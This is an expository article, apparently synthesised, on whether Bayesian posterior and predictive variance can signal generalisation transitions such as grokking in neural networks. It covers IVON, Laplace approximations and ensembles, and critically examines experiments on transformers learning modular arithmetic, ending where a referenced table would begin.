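# Posterior and predictive variance as signals of generalisation transitions during neural network training

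## Delayed generalisation and the kinds of uncertainty that can be measured

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on data outside the training set. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A good fit does not guarantee generalisation. Some networks reproduce every training example but fail on nearly all new data, and begin to succeed on new data only after much more training. This change, which is often abrupt, is called a generalisation transition.

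Bayesian statistics may offer a second way to study such transitions. A Bayesian treatment keeps a probability distribution over settings of the weights, rather than the single setting that ordinary training keeps. The spread of that distribution and the spread of the resulting predictions both measure uncertainty. Researchers have only recently asked whether either spread changes when a network starts to generalise, and whether it does so early enough to be useful, and there is only a little direct evidence so far.

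### Loss, accuracy and grokking

Each training step changes the network's weights slightly, in a direction that should lower the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The loss on an example is 0.105 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training loss is the average over the training examples, and test loss is the average over examples that the network never trains on. Accuracy is a cruder measure because it counts only the share of examples on which the correct answer gets the highest probability, regardless of the margin.

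*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report test accuracy rising orders of magnitude later in training than training accuracy. It trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at a fixed modulus as hours do on a clock. With modulus 97, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 exceeds 97 by 13. Division reverses multiplication, so 5 ÷ 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which exceeds 97 by 5. The network received each equation as a string of symbols and had to supply the last one. Nothing in the symbols indicated numerical order, so the task was like filling the gaps in a table whose rows and columns have meaningless labels. For division that table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells, and the training set held a random half of them.

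Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, then fell. A network that assigns equal probability to each of 97 answers has a loss of ln 97, about 4.57, on every question. A network that is confident and wrong has a higher loss, so test loss can rise while test accuracy stays at chance.

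Grokking is a generalisation transition that comes long after the network has fitted its training set. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that the definition is not strict, and that researchers tend to consider a case more grokking-like when the delay is longer and the jump in test performance steeper. The steepness depends partly on which metric is plotted, since accuracy can jump when the correct answer becomes the most probable one, even if its probability has been rising gradually for some time. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, therefore define grokking as training loss falling much earlier than test loss.

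Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation in linear regression, Gaussian processes (a Bayesian method for fitting functions) and Bayesian neural networks, so it is not specific to transformers. But Jeffares and van der Schaar note that it mostly appears on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. Power and colleagues also found that it depends on dataset size. When they trained on 25 to 30% of the multiplication table for rearrangements of five objects, each further 1% cut in the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50% but hardly changed the time to fit the training set.

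### Three ways for a loss curve to miss the change

"The loss does not show the transition" can mean several things, and a variance measure would have to do a different job in each.

In the division experiment, the training curve was the only one that did not show the delayed generalisation. That curve is nearly flat by the time generalisation occurs, and it would look much the same if generalisation never occurred. On the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, Power and colleagues' networks memorised the training set but never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Anyone with a labelled test set can tell the two outcomes apart, so a variance measure is useful here only if it is label-free, that is, computable on new inputs without their correct answers. This has no practical benefit in modular arithmetic, where the correct answers are easy to compute, but it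 would matter on tasks where someone has to pay for each label.

In a harder case, the test curve shows the transition only as it happens. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Test accuracy jumped after around 10,000 passes through the data. They analysed the trained network and found that it performed addition as rotation around a circle, at five frequencies. They then computed two further losses at earlier stages of training, one after keeping only those five frequencies and one after removing them. Both changed steadily before the jump. In their account, the network first memorises the training data, then builds the general mechanism while the memorised answers still interfere, and finally loses the memorised part, with test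 accuracy jumping only in that last phase.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a similar gap in a model simple enough to solve. One input feature determines the label and all the others are noise. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio of the model's weight on the useful feature to the overall size of its weights on the noise, and it reaches 95% when that ratio is about 1.64. The weight on the useful feature can be close to its final value while leftover noise weights still reduce accuracy.

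A network therefore sometimes changes in detectable ways before the test curve moves. To detect such a change, a variance measure must give a signal some number of training steps before the transition, called the lead time, and give no signal in runs without a transition. The lead time also depends on which event counts as the transition. In the division experiment, a signal at step 300,000 would have come well before near-perfect test accuracy but well after the test loss began to fall. Giving a signal before accuracy rises is easier than giving one before the loss falls. Nanda and colleagues' measures do change before the jump in test performance, but the researchers needed a fully trained network and a full explanation of how it worked to build them. A variance measure that gave the same warning without that work would be an improvement.

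Finally, some transitions leave almost no mark on the overall training or test loss. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that if a model acquires many separate abilities, each abruptly but at different times, the average loss over all of them can still decline smoothly. They cite language models' ability to use earlier text in a passage. Researchers isolated this ability by subtracting the loss at the 50th token (a word or word fragment) from the loss at the 500th. The difference changed sharply during a short stretch of training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. Barez and colleagues add that most transitions are too small to produce even a bump, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence that no transition occurred.

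A new signal would be most valuable, and hardest to check, when no loss curve moves. If uncertainty drops in that case, researchers still have to show that the network has gained an ability, either by testing for that ability or by examining the network's internals. Averaging can also hide changes in an uncertainty curve, just as it does in a loss curve. If only 1% of inputs require the new ability, a drop in uncertainty confined to those inputs will barely shift the mean over all of them.

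### Posterior variance and predictive variance

The prior is a probability distribution over the weights before any data comes in. Multiply the prior probability of each weight setting by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under that setting, rescale so that everything sums to one, and the result is the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

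where θ stands for the weights and D for the training data. Priors can sound remote from ordinary training, but a common one hides inside it. Weight decay, a routine adjustment that shrinks every weight a little at each step, acts as a preference for weights near zero, and Power and colleagues discuss it in those terms. In their experiments it more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most other interventions. (It is not essential to grokking: their headline division run had none, and Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking without it.)

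Posterior variance is the spread of the weights under the posterior. Predictive variance is the spread of the predictions on a given input, measured by running that input through the network with several weight settings drawn from the posterior and comparing the predictions.

Posterior variance and predictive variance need not change together. Gning and Dohmatob's model contains two weights, *u* and *v*, that affect the output only through their product. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) are far apart as weights but give identical predictions, so a posterior spread widely along the curve *uv* = 6 has large posterior variance and no predictive variance. When an output is very sensitive to a weight, even a small posterior variance in that weight produces a large predictive variance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the usual Bayesian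 convention that a less concentrated posterior means a more uncertain learner, and applies it to both the posterior and the resulting distribution over predictions. In a network where many weight settings give the same predictions, showing that one of these distributions has become more concentrated does not establish that the other has.

The exact posterior does not change during training, because the prior and the data that determine it stay fixed. Researchers cannot feasibly compute it for neural networks, so they use an approximate posterior, a simpler distribution that they either train alongside the weights or build around the weights reached so far. This approximation does change during training, so any curve of variance against training time depends partly on the network and partly on how the posterior was approximated.

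### Splitting the uncertainty in a prediction

Most of the relevant work measures predictive spread with entropy instead of variance in the strict sense. The entropy of a set of probabilities is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Given S weight samples θ₁ to θ_S, the total uncertainty about an input *x* splits exactly in two:

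$$\underbrace{H\!\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)\right]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta_s)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \text{epistemic}$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual predictions, the part that would remain even if the right weights were known. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between total and aleatoric uncertainty, and it comes from disagreement among the samples. It is never negative because it equals the average divergence of each sample's prediction from the mean prediction (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

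Suppose two weight samples answer a yes/no question, one giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their mean prediction is an even split, with entropy ln 2 = 0.693. Each sample's own prediction is fairly confident, with entropy 0.325. The remaining 0.368 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the disagreement between the samples. The variance of the two "yes" probabilities, 0.16, measures the same disagreement on another scale.

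| Probabilities of (yes, no) from the two samples | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) twice, when the answer is "no" | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Epistemic uncertainty is zero in both the second row, where both samples give uninformative predictions, and the third, where both assign high probability to a wrong answer. The formula does not include the correct answer, so the measure needs no labels, but a low value cannot by itself show that a network is right. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposed the measure for a more modest purpose, choosing the next example to label. The method selects inputs where the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual weight settings give confident predictions, because the settings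 disagree most on those inputs.

Wimmer and colleagues accept the calculation but dispute that its two terms measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the probability of "yes" could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally plausible, which is the standard way to represent complete ignorance. Epistemic uncertainty is then only 0.193 nats. If the probability must instead be either 0 or 1, each equally likely, epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.693 nats, even though the learner has ruled out every value in between. They also argue that whenever the learner's knowledge is incomplete, the aleatoric figure partly reflects that gap in knowledge. Modular division illustrates the problem. Every complete equation has exactly one right answer, so the data contain no noise, and any aleatoric uncertainty measured in a half-trained network comes from its incomplete learning.

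The number of samples also limits the epistemic part of the estimate, which cannot exceed ln S with S samples. Ten samples therefore cap it at 2.30 nats, even on a question with 97 possible answers, where total entropy can reach 4.57 nats. Wimmer and colleagues warn that small ensembles make this part of the estimate especially unreliable. These problems make absolute values hard to interpret, but the estimate can still be tracked over time if every point on the curve uses the same method and number of samples.

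### Why disagreement might fall

The intuition that needs testing is that epistemic uncertainty on new inputs falls as the network generalises. The network trains on 4,656 of the 9,312 cells in the division table. Any way of filling in the other 4,656 is compatible with a perfect training score, but only one is correct division. If the posterior is spread over networks that have memorised the training cells, its samples should agree on those cells and disagree on the rest. Once it concentrates on networks that follow the division rule, its samples should agree on every cell. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) reports a fall of this kind in transformers that learn modular arithmetic.

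The argument assumes that the posterior samples disagree about the empty cells before the network generalises. An approximate posterior concentrated tightly around one trained network may contain only near-copies of it, which all fill those cells with the same wrong answers, leaving no disagreement to decrease. An untrained network whose outputs are close to uniform over all the answers also has almost no epistemic uncertainty, as in the table's second row, so epistemic uncertainty would have to rise during memorisation before it could fall.

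The intuition also leaves open when the fall in variance would occur. In Nanda and colleagues' account, the general mechanism forms well before test accuracy jumps, and the jump comes only after the memorised answers have gone. If samples begin to agree as soon as they share the mechanism, variance would fall early enough to serve as a warning. If they keep disagreeing for as long as each carries its own memorised remnants, variance would fall at the same time as test accuracy jumps.

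## How posterior variance is estimated while a network trains

Researchers can approximate a network's posterior during training in several ways, which differ in how much computation they need and which parts of the exact posterior they leave out.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

A researcher can easily compute how many times more probable one weight setting is than another under the posterior. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux*, e<sup>−*L*</sup> is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, where *L* is the total training loss, including the weight-decay penalty. But the posterior's spread depends on the whole distribution, and measuring it exactly means adding up that product over every possible weight setting. For a network with only 1,000 weights, a grid of ten values per weight has 10<sup>1000</sup> points, and each point requires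 a full pass through the training data.

Long sampling runs can come close to the exact posterior for small networks, but they take a great deal of computation. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, describe a 2021 competition that scored approximate methods against a reference posterior computed on hundreds of TPUs (processors designed for neural networks). Few researchers could repeat that computation at every stage of a training run.

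### Variational inference and IVON

Variational inference starts from a family of simple distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, so the approximate posterior *q* consists of a mean *m* and a standard deviation σ for each weight. Researchers call this a factorised or mean-field Gaussian. The search minimises

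$$\mathcal{L}(q) = N\,\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\bar{\ell}(\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

where the first term averages the training loss over weights drawn from *q*, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* lies from the prior. *N* is the effective sample size, normally the number of training examples.

The two terms pull the width of *q* in opposite directions. Near a minimum, random displacements raise the loss, and they raise it more where the curvature is high, that is, where the slope changes quickly as the weight moves. For one weight with curvature *h*, a spread of σ adds *Nh*σ²/2 to the first term. With a Gaussian prior, the part of the second term that depends on σ is *Nd*σ²/2 − ln σ, where *d* is the strength of the prior per training example. The sum is smallest at

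$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h+d)}}$$

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), the optimiser that Shen and colleagues introduced, keeps this relation true throughout training. Each step runs as follows:

1. Draw one weight vector θ from *q*, by adding random noise of size σ to each mean.
2. Compute the gradient *ĝ* of the loss at θ on a small batch of training examples, as in ordinary training.
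3. Estimate the curvature for each weight as *ĥ* = *ĝ*(θ − *m*)/σ².
4. Blend *ĝ* and *ĥ* into running averages *g* and *h*, with a small correction that keeps *h* + *d* positive.
5. Move each mean by −α(*g* + *dm*)/(*h* + *d*), where α is the learning rate.
6. Recompute σ from the formula above.

The third step's estimate of curvature comes from a single gradient and is very noisy. Suppose that at the mean the loss has a slope of 0.05 and a curvature of 1, and that σ is 0.01. A draw one standard deviation above the mean has a gradient of 0.06, so *ĥ* is 0.06 × 0.01/0.0001 = 6. A draw one standard deviation below has a gradient of 0.04, and *ĥ* is −4. The two estimates average to the true curvature of 1, but each is far from it. IVON therefore averages the estimates over a very long stretch of training. Shen and colleagues recommend giving each new estimate a weight of about one in 100,000,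 and report that training can become unstable when the weight is ten times larger.

With *N* = 10,000, a weight has a standard deviation of 0.01 when *h* + *d* is 1, and 0.1 when *h* + *d* is 0.01. If *h* is close to zero and *d* is 0.00001, the training data barely constrain the weight, and the prior alone sets its standard deviation at about 3.2.

The overall level of σ depends a good deal on the experimenter's settings. Shen and colleagues warn that too small an *N* can make training unstable, and too large an *N* can shrink the posterior until it is of little use. The starting value of *h* also matters. When they trained a small image classifier on ten categories, a starting value of 0.5 led to 92.7% accuracy. With 0.001, which makes the initial σ roughly 20 times larger, the network never did better than chance.

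The long average also limits how fast σ can change. Qchohi and Rossi started *h* at 1, gave each new estimate a weight of one in 100,000, and trained most of their networks for 100,000 steps. The starting value still has about 37% of the weight in the average at the end of such a run. Over any 1,000 steps, *h* can fall by only about 1%, provided the new estimates do not average below zero, so σ can rise by only about 0.5%. σ can fall faster, but for *h* to double in 1,000 steps, the new estimates would have to average about 100 times its current value. An abrupt drop in epistemic uncertainty during such a run is therefore more likely to come from the means moving to a region where the same noise in the weights disturbs the predictions less than from a fall in σ.

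IVON needs little computation for a Bayesian method. Shen and colleagues say it needs nearly the same amount as AdamW, a standard optimiser, and their timings on a small image network agree. The gap was wider on GPT-2, an early language model, where IVON took 18.5 hours and AdamW 15.0 with 125 million weights, and 44.7 and 37.5 hours with 355 million. Reading off σ takes no extra computation. Predictive variance needs one pass through the network per weight sample, and Qchohi and Rossi used 16 or 64 samples.

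### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation leaves training alone and adds the distribution afterwards. Near a minimum θ̂ of the total loss the slope is zero, so the loss is approximately a quadratic bowl:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\hat\theta), \qquad p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta,\; H^{-1}\big)$$

The curvature matrix *H*, or Hessian, has a row and a column for every weight, and each entry gives the change in one weight's slope when another weight moves. Its inverse is the Gaussian's covariance, which contains the weights' variances and the correlations between them. With a single weight, *H* is *N*(*h* + *d*) and the standard deviation is 1/√(*N*(*h* + *d*)), as in IVON. However, IVON averages the curvature over the region that *q* covers and over many past steps, whereas Laplace takes it at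 one point. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits MacKay with the first extensive study of the method for neural networks, in 1992.

A network with a million weights has a curvature matrix (the Hessian) with a trillion entries, so every practical version approximates it. Most replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which has no negative curvature in any direction and so cannot imply a negative variance. The versions that need the least computation keep only the diagonal, which discards all correlations. The Kronecker factorisation keeps some of the correlations within a layer and drops those between layers. It approximates the curvature between two weights in a layer as the product of one number for their inputs and one for their outputs. The last layer of Qchohi and Rossi's transformer has 14,848 weights linking 512 features to 29 possible answers. Its full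 curvature matrix would have about 220 million entries, but the two Kronecker factors have about 263,000 between them.

Another common way to reduce computation is to apply the Laplace approximation to the last layer only and hold the rest of the network fixed. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this neglects the uncertainty in all the other layers. All weight samples then share the same internal features and differ only in how they turn those features into an answer. This matters for grokking because, in the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the transition involved building a new internal mechanism, and a last-layer posterior contains no alternative versions of such a mechanism.

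A Laplace approximation is valid only around the weights at which it was fitted. As training continues, its centre and curvature go out of date, so tracking variance over training requires saving the network at intervals and refitting at each checkpoint, with a pass through the training data every time. The derivation also assumes that the network has reached a minimum. During the long plateau before grokking, the training loss is low but the weights are still moving, so the gradient is not exactly zero, as the formula assumes it is. Qchohi and Rossi fitted Laplace only to their final networks, so their Laplace results compare finished models and do not show how uncertainty changed during training.

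### Dropout, ensembles and Langevin sampling

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, running the same input through the network many times and using the spread of the outputs as an estimate of uncertainty. It adds no computation to training, but the usual interpretation holds only if the network was trained with dropout.

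*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) describes dropout as multiplying a weight *w* by zero with probability *p* and by one otherwise. This gives the weight a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*w*², which follows from *p* and *w* and is not itself learned. If weight decay halves a weight from 2 to 1 at *p* = 0.5, its variance falls from 1 to 0.25, whether or not the data have become more informative about the weight.

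An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points, and its disagreement is the spread of their predictions. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used ensembles of five or ten networks, which take five or ten times the compute of training one. Ensembling is the only method described here that routinely includes solutions far from one another. However, the members are not samples from the posterior, because training does not ensure that the share of members reaching a solution matches its posterior probability. If the members generalise at different training steps, part of their disagreement during a transition reflects those differences in timing.

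The spread of the weights across an ensemble is not very informative, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the weights without changing the function. Rosso and colleagues note that such reorderings create exponentially many copies of each solution. IVON and Laplace fit a single Gaussian around one copy. Omitting the other copies doesn't affect the predictions, but these methods also omit distant solutions that make different predictions.

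Langevin sampling starts from a checkpoint and continues with noisy gradient steps:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla L(\theta_k) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_k$$

where η is the step size and ξ<sub>k</sub> is fresh Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 for each weight. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the visited settings are distributed approximately according to the posterior. In practice each step uses only a batch of the data, and a short run explores only the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. Unlike a factorised Gaussian, the samples can follow curved valleys and preserve correlations. But each checkpoint needs its own run of hundreds or thousands of gradient steps, and those steps also train the network. A run that starts just before a transition could drift towards the generalising solution, and its spread would then describe a later stage of training than the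 checkpoint it started from.

### How independence between weights distorts the variance

The textbook claim that factorised Gaussians understate uncertainty is right for weights but often wrong for predictions, as Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. They studied linear regression, where the exact posterior is available for comparison.

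In a version of their two-feature example, half of the 100 training inputs are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), so the two features are always equal. The noise and the prior on each weight both have variance 1. The data determine the sum of the two weights closely but give no information about their difference.

| | Exact posterior | Factorised Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 0.502 | 0.0099 |
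| Predictive variance at (1, 1), as in the training data | 0.00995 | 0.0198 |
| Predictive variance at (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2.0 | 0.0198 |

Under the exact posterior each weight can vary widely, because whenever one is high the other is low and their sum barely changes. The factorised Gaussian treats the weights as independent, so they cannot compensate for each other, and it has to make each weight's variance about 50 times smaller. Even then the two variances add, so predictive variance on familiar inputs is about twice the exact value. On the unfamiliar input it is 100 times too small. Odgers and colleagues prove that the ratio of approximate to exact predictive variance, averaged over the principal directions of the exact posterior, always equals one. In this example the ratios are 1.99 and 0.01.

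When the prior treats all weights alike, the factorised Gaussian's average predictive variance on inputs distributed like the training data is provably never lower than the exact posterior's. In an extreme case with many dimensions, its predictive variance on such inputs does not fall below the prior's, however much the exact posterior's variance falls. The proofs cover only linear regression, but IVON uses the same kind of factorised Gaussian, so its epistemic uncertainty could be too high on some inputs and too low on others within the same network.

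The best-known limit for neural networks concerns inputs that lie between two groups of training data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reported that mean-field inference did well on standard regression benchmarks but could fail catastrophically on test inputs from such a gap. Foong and colleagues then proved why for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. On certain line segments between two inputs, the predictive variance cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the ends with a factorised Gaussian, or the larger of the two with Monte Carlo dropout. If such a segment joins the two groups of data and the variance is low at both ends, it must also be low in the gap. A better optimiser or prior cannot fix this, because the bounds hold for every distribution in the approximating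 family. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that serves as the reference for small networks, gave markedly higher variance in the gap on the same problem.

Depth removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers both families can represent any continuous mean and variance functions, but they found that training often still produced overconfident solutions. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. Its deeper mean-field networks did show extra uncertainty in the gap, though not as fully as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Shen and colleagues also give an example where IVON handles the gap well. None of these results concerns transformers on modular arithmetic, where the symbols have no built-in order and "between" has no obvious meaning, but they show that the approximation alone can make samples agree on unseen inputs.

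*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) restores part of the missing structure by writing each layer's weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and placing the distributions on those. Weights that share a factor then vary together, and the posterior needs far fewer numbers than one mean and one variance per weight, but the method rules out any weight matrix without this low-rank form.

### Weight variance as inverse curvature

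IVON and Laplace both calculate a weight's variance from *N*, *d* and the curvature. *N* and *d* normally stay fixed during a run, so the variance changes only when the measured curvature does. The variance also falls with more data by construction, since doubling *N* at the same curvature halves it. Rosso and colleagues note that the classical theorem behind this 1/*N* rule assumes that different weights give different functions, which is not true of large networks.

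*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews evidence that deep networks have a few directions of high curvature and very many nearly flat ones, so that the prior, or a constant added for numerical stability, largely determines the inverse curvature. This makes the average variance over all weights a poor summary. In the earlier example with *N* = 10,000, a single weight governed by the prior has a variance of 10, which equals the combined variance of 100,000 weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average therefore depends mostly on how many weights are unconstrained and on a number that the experimenter chose. The value of *d* can also be unclear. Qchohi and Rossi give it as 10<sup>−6</sup> in one place and 10<sup>−5</sup> in another when describing their IVON runs, a difference that changes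 σ by a factor of 3.2 for an unconstrained weight.

Curvature can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. One example is the earlier model whose output is the product of two weights, *u* and *v*, trained with half the squared error to output 6. The curvature is *v*² for *u* and *u*² for *v*. At (2, 3), ignoring the prior, the variances of *u* and *v* are 1/(9*N*) and 1/(4*N*), which add up to 0.36/*N*. At (1, 6) they are 1/(36*N*) and 1/*N*, which add up to 1.03/*N*. The total weight variance is nearly three times as large at the second point, although the model outputs 6 at both.

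Predictive variance is less exposed to this problem. To a first approximation, Grünefeld and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\big] \approx g(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,g(x)$$

where Σ is the covariance of the weights and *g*(*x*) is now the gradient of the prediction, that is, how strongly each weight affects it. In the product model the sensitivities are *v* and *u*, they cancel the variances exactly, and the result is 2/*N* at both points.

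Grünefeld and colleagues tested such estimates against long sampling runs on small synthetic problems. On nonlinear regression, the Laplace version ranked inputs by uncertainty almost as the sampling runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, and the squared gradient without curvature information reached 0.81. On binary classification, the gradient-only estimate's correlation ranged from 0.99 on a linear problem to 0.44 on one with ring-shaped classes. These results indicate that much of the variation in predictive variance between inputs can come from the gradient, but the tests did not compare stages of training.

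Predictive variance can therefore fall during training for at least two reasons. The curvature may have risen and narrowed the posterior, or the network may have moved to weights where its predictions are less sensitive to noise. Either could accompany generalisation. Shen and colleagues, for instance, suspect that IVON performs well partly because it favours regions of low curvature, where a posterior of this kind is wider. A curve of epistemic uncertainty alone cannot distinguish the two causes, but an experiment that records σ and the sensitivity of the predictions separately at each checkpoint could.

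## Epistemic uncertainty in transformers that learn modular arithmetic

The most direct evidence that uncertainty changes when a network generalises comes from Qchohi and Rossi. They trained transformers on modular arithmetic, measured the disagreement between weight samples, and concluded that epistemic uncertainty collapses when a network groks. Part of their evidence comes from tracking uncertainty through training, but much of the rest comes from comparing networks that had already finished training, which cannot show when uncertainty changed.

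### The task

Every problem uses the same formula:

$$z = (ax + by) \bmod 29$$

The coefficients *a* and *b* define a task, but the network never receives them. It receives a sequence of 32 triplets (*x*, *y*, *z*) from one task and has to predict each *z* from its *x* and *y* and all the earlier triplets. If the coefficients are 3 and 5, for example, the inputs (2, 1) give 11 and (1, 3) give 18. Those two triplets are enough to solve for *a* and *b*, and then to calculate that (10, 4) gives 21, because 30 + 20 = 50, which is 21 modulo 29. Two triplets fix the coefficients unless one input pair is a multiple of the other, so a perfect solver would have to guess the first two answers in a sequence but could calculate nearly all the others.

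In in-context learning, a network picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. There are 29 × 29 = 841 possible tasks, and each has its own table of 841 answers. A network could do well on its training tasks by memorising their tables and using the first few triplets to identify the right one. That strategy fails on a new task, because the network has no table for it. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) designed these tasks in *Learning to grok*. They trained transformers on some of the tasks and tested them on the others. As the number of training tasks grew, the networks moved from solving only familiar tasks to solving new ones.

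Qchohi and Rossi held back some of the input pairs as well as some of the tasks, which gives three kinds of test:

| | Input pairs used in training | Held-out input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Training data | Test of new inputs |
| New tasks | Test of new tasks | Test of both at once, the hardest |

The network was a transformer with six layers, four attention heads, a width of 512 and about 19 million weights. It trained on 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tasks. Following He and colleagues, the researchers drew between 8 and 128 base tasks and expanded each draw fourfold with related tasks. Another 256 tasks served as the new tasks. The training inputs were 30% to 80% of the 841 pairs, in steps of 10%. Four random seeds per combination gave 120 networks for each training method. Training lasted 100,000 steps, or 200,000 for the networks trained on 512 tasks.

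Qchohi and Rossi trained one set of networks with AdamW and then fitted a Laplace approximation to the last layer. They trained the other set with IVON. They measured uncertainty in both sets with 16 or 64 weight samples. With 16 samples, epistemic uncertainty cannot exceed 2.77 nats, while total uncertainty over 29 answers can reach 3.37 nats.

### Comparing finished networks

Accuracy on new tasks rises in networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks, and epistemic uncertainty drops in the same part of the grid. Aleatoric uncertainty stays high.

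That last result seems odd because modular arithmetic contains no noise. Averaging over the sequence may explain part of it. Qchohi and Rossi calculated uncertainty both over all 32 answers and on the final answer alone. A perfect solver still has to guess the first two answers, at 3.37 nats each, which adds about 0.21 nats to the average over the sequence. By the final answer, 31 triplets have appeared and a perfect solver no longer has to guess. Any remaining aleatoric uncertainty on that answer comes from incomplete learning, as Wimmer and colleagues' criticism of the measure would suggest.

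A network can have high aleatoric uncertainty and still be accurate. Suppose every weight sample gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and divides the rest equally among the other 28. The correct answer always has the highest probability, so accuracy is 100%. Epistemic uncertainty is zero because the samples agree exactly, but aleatoric uncertainty is 2.67 nats, which is most of the maximum. Anyone who tracked only the total uncertainty of such a network could miss much of the change.

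The Laplace maps cover only final weights. They show which combinations of task count and data fraction produced networks that generalise and whose samples agree, but a network whose epistemic uncertainty stayed low throughout training would look the same on them as one whose uncertainty rose and then collapsed.

IVON and Laplace give different results on the hardest test, which uses new tasks and held-out inputs. The approximations may explain this, because the Laplace samples vary only the last layer and IVON's vary all 19 million weights. But the difference could also come from the networks, which were trained differently. The Laplace network was trained using AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and a peak learning rate of 0.00015, which shrinks each weight by 0.015% per step. IVON used a peak learning rate of 0.5 and a weight decay of either 10<sup>−6</sup> or 10<sup>−5</sup>. For a weight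 whose curvature estimate is still near its starting value of 1, AdamW's shrinkage is 300 or 30 times faster, depending on which weight decay is right. Weight decay had a large effect on generalisation in Power and colleagues' experiments, so the two networks may behave differently on new tasks. Fitting the Laplace approximation to the mean weights that IVON found would separate the two explanations.

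### A confound in the sample size

The choice of effective sample size, *N*, also makes the IVON map harder to read as evidence about generalisation. IVON's standard deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, and Qchohi and Rossi set *N* to the number of training input pairs multiplied by the number of training tasks. Going from 32 to 512 tasks therefore multiplies *N* by 16 and, at equal curvature, divides every weight's standard deviation by four. To a first approximation, predictive variance would fall to a sixteenth even if the network had learned nothing new from the extra tasks. The share of training inputs also rises from 30% to 80% across the grid, so the standard deviation differs by a factor of about 6.5 between the smallest and largest settings, again at equal curvature.

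This is an inference from the published settings, and nobody has measured how much of the reported drop it explains. The condition of equal curvature is somewhat realistic, because all the IVON runs share the same starting curvature, which still makes up 37% of the slow-moving average after 100,000 steps and 14% after 200,000. The table shows what this implies for networks trained on 80% of the inputs. The last column is for a weight that barely affects the loss, so its new curvature estimates average zero.

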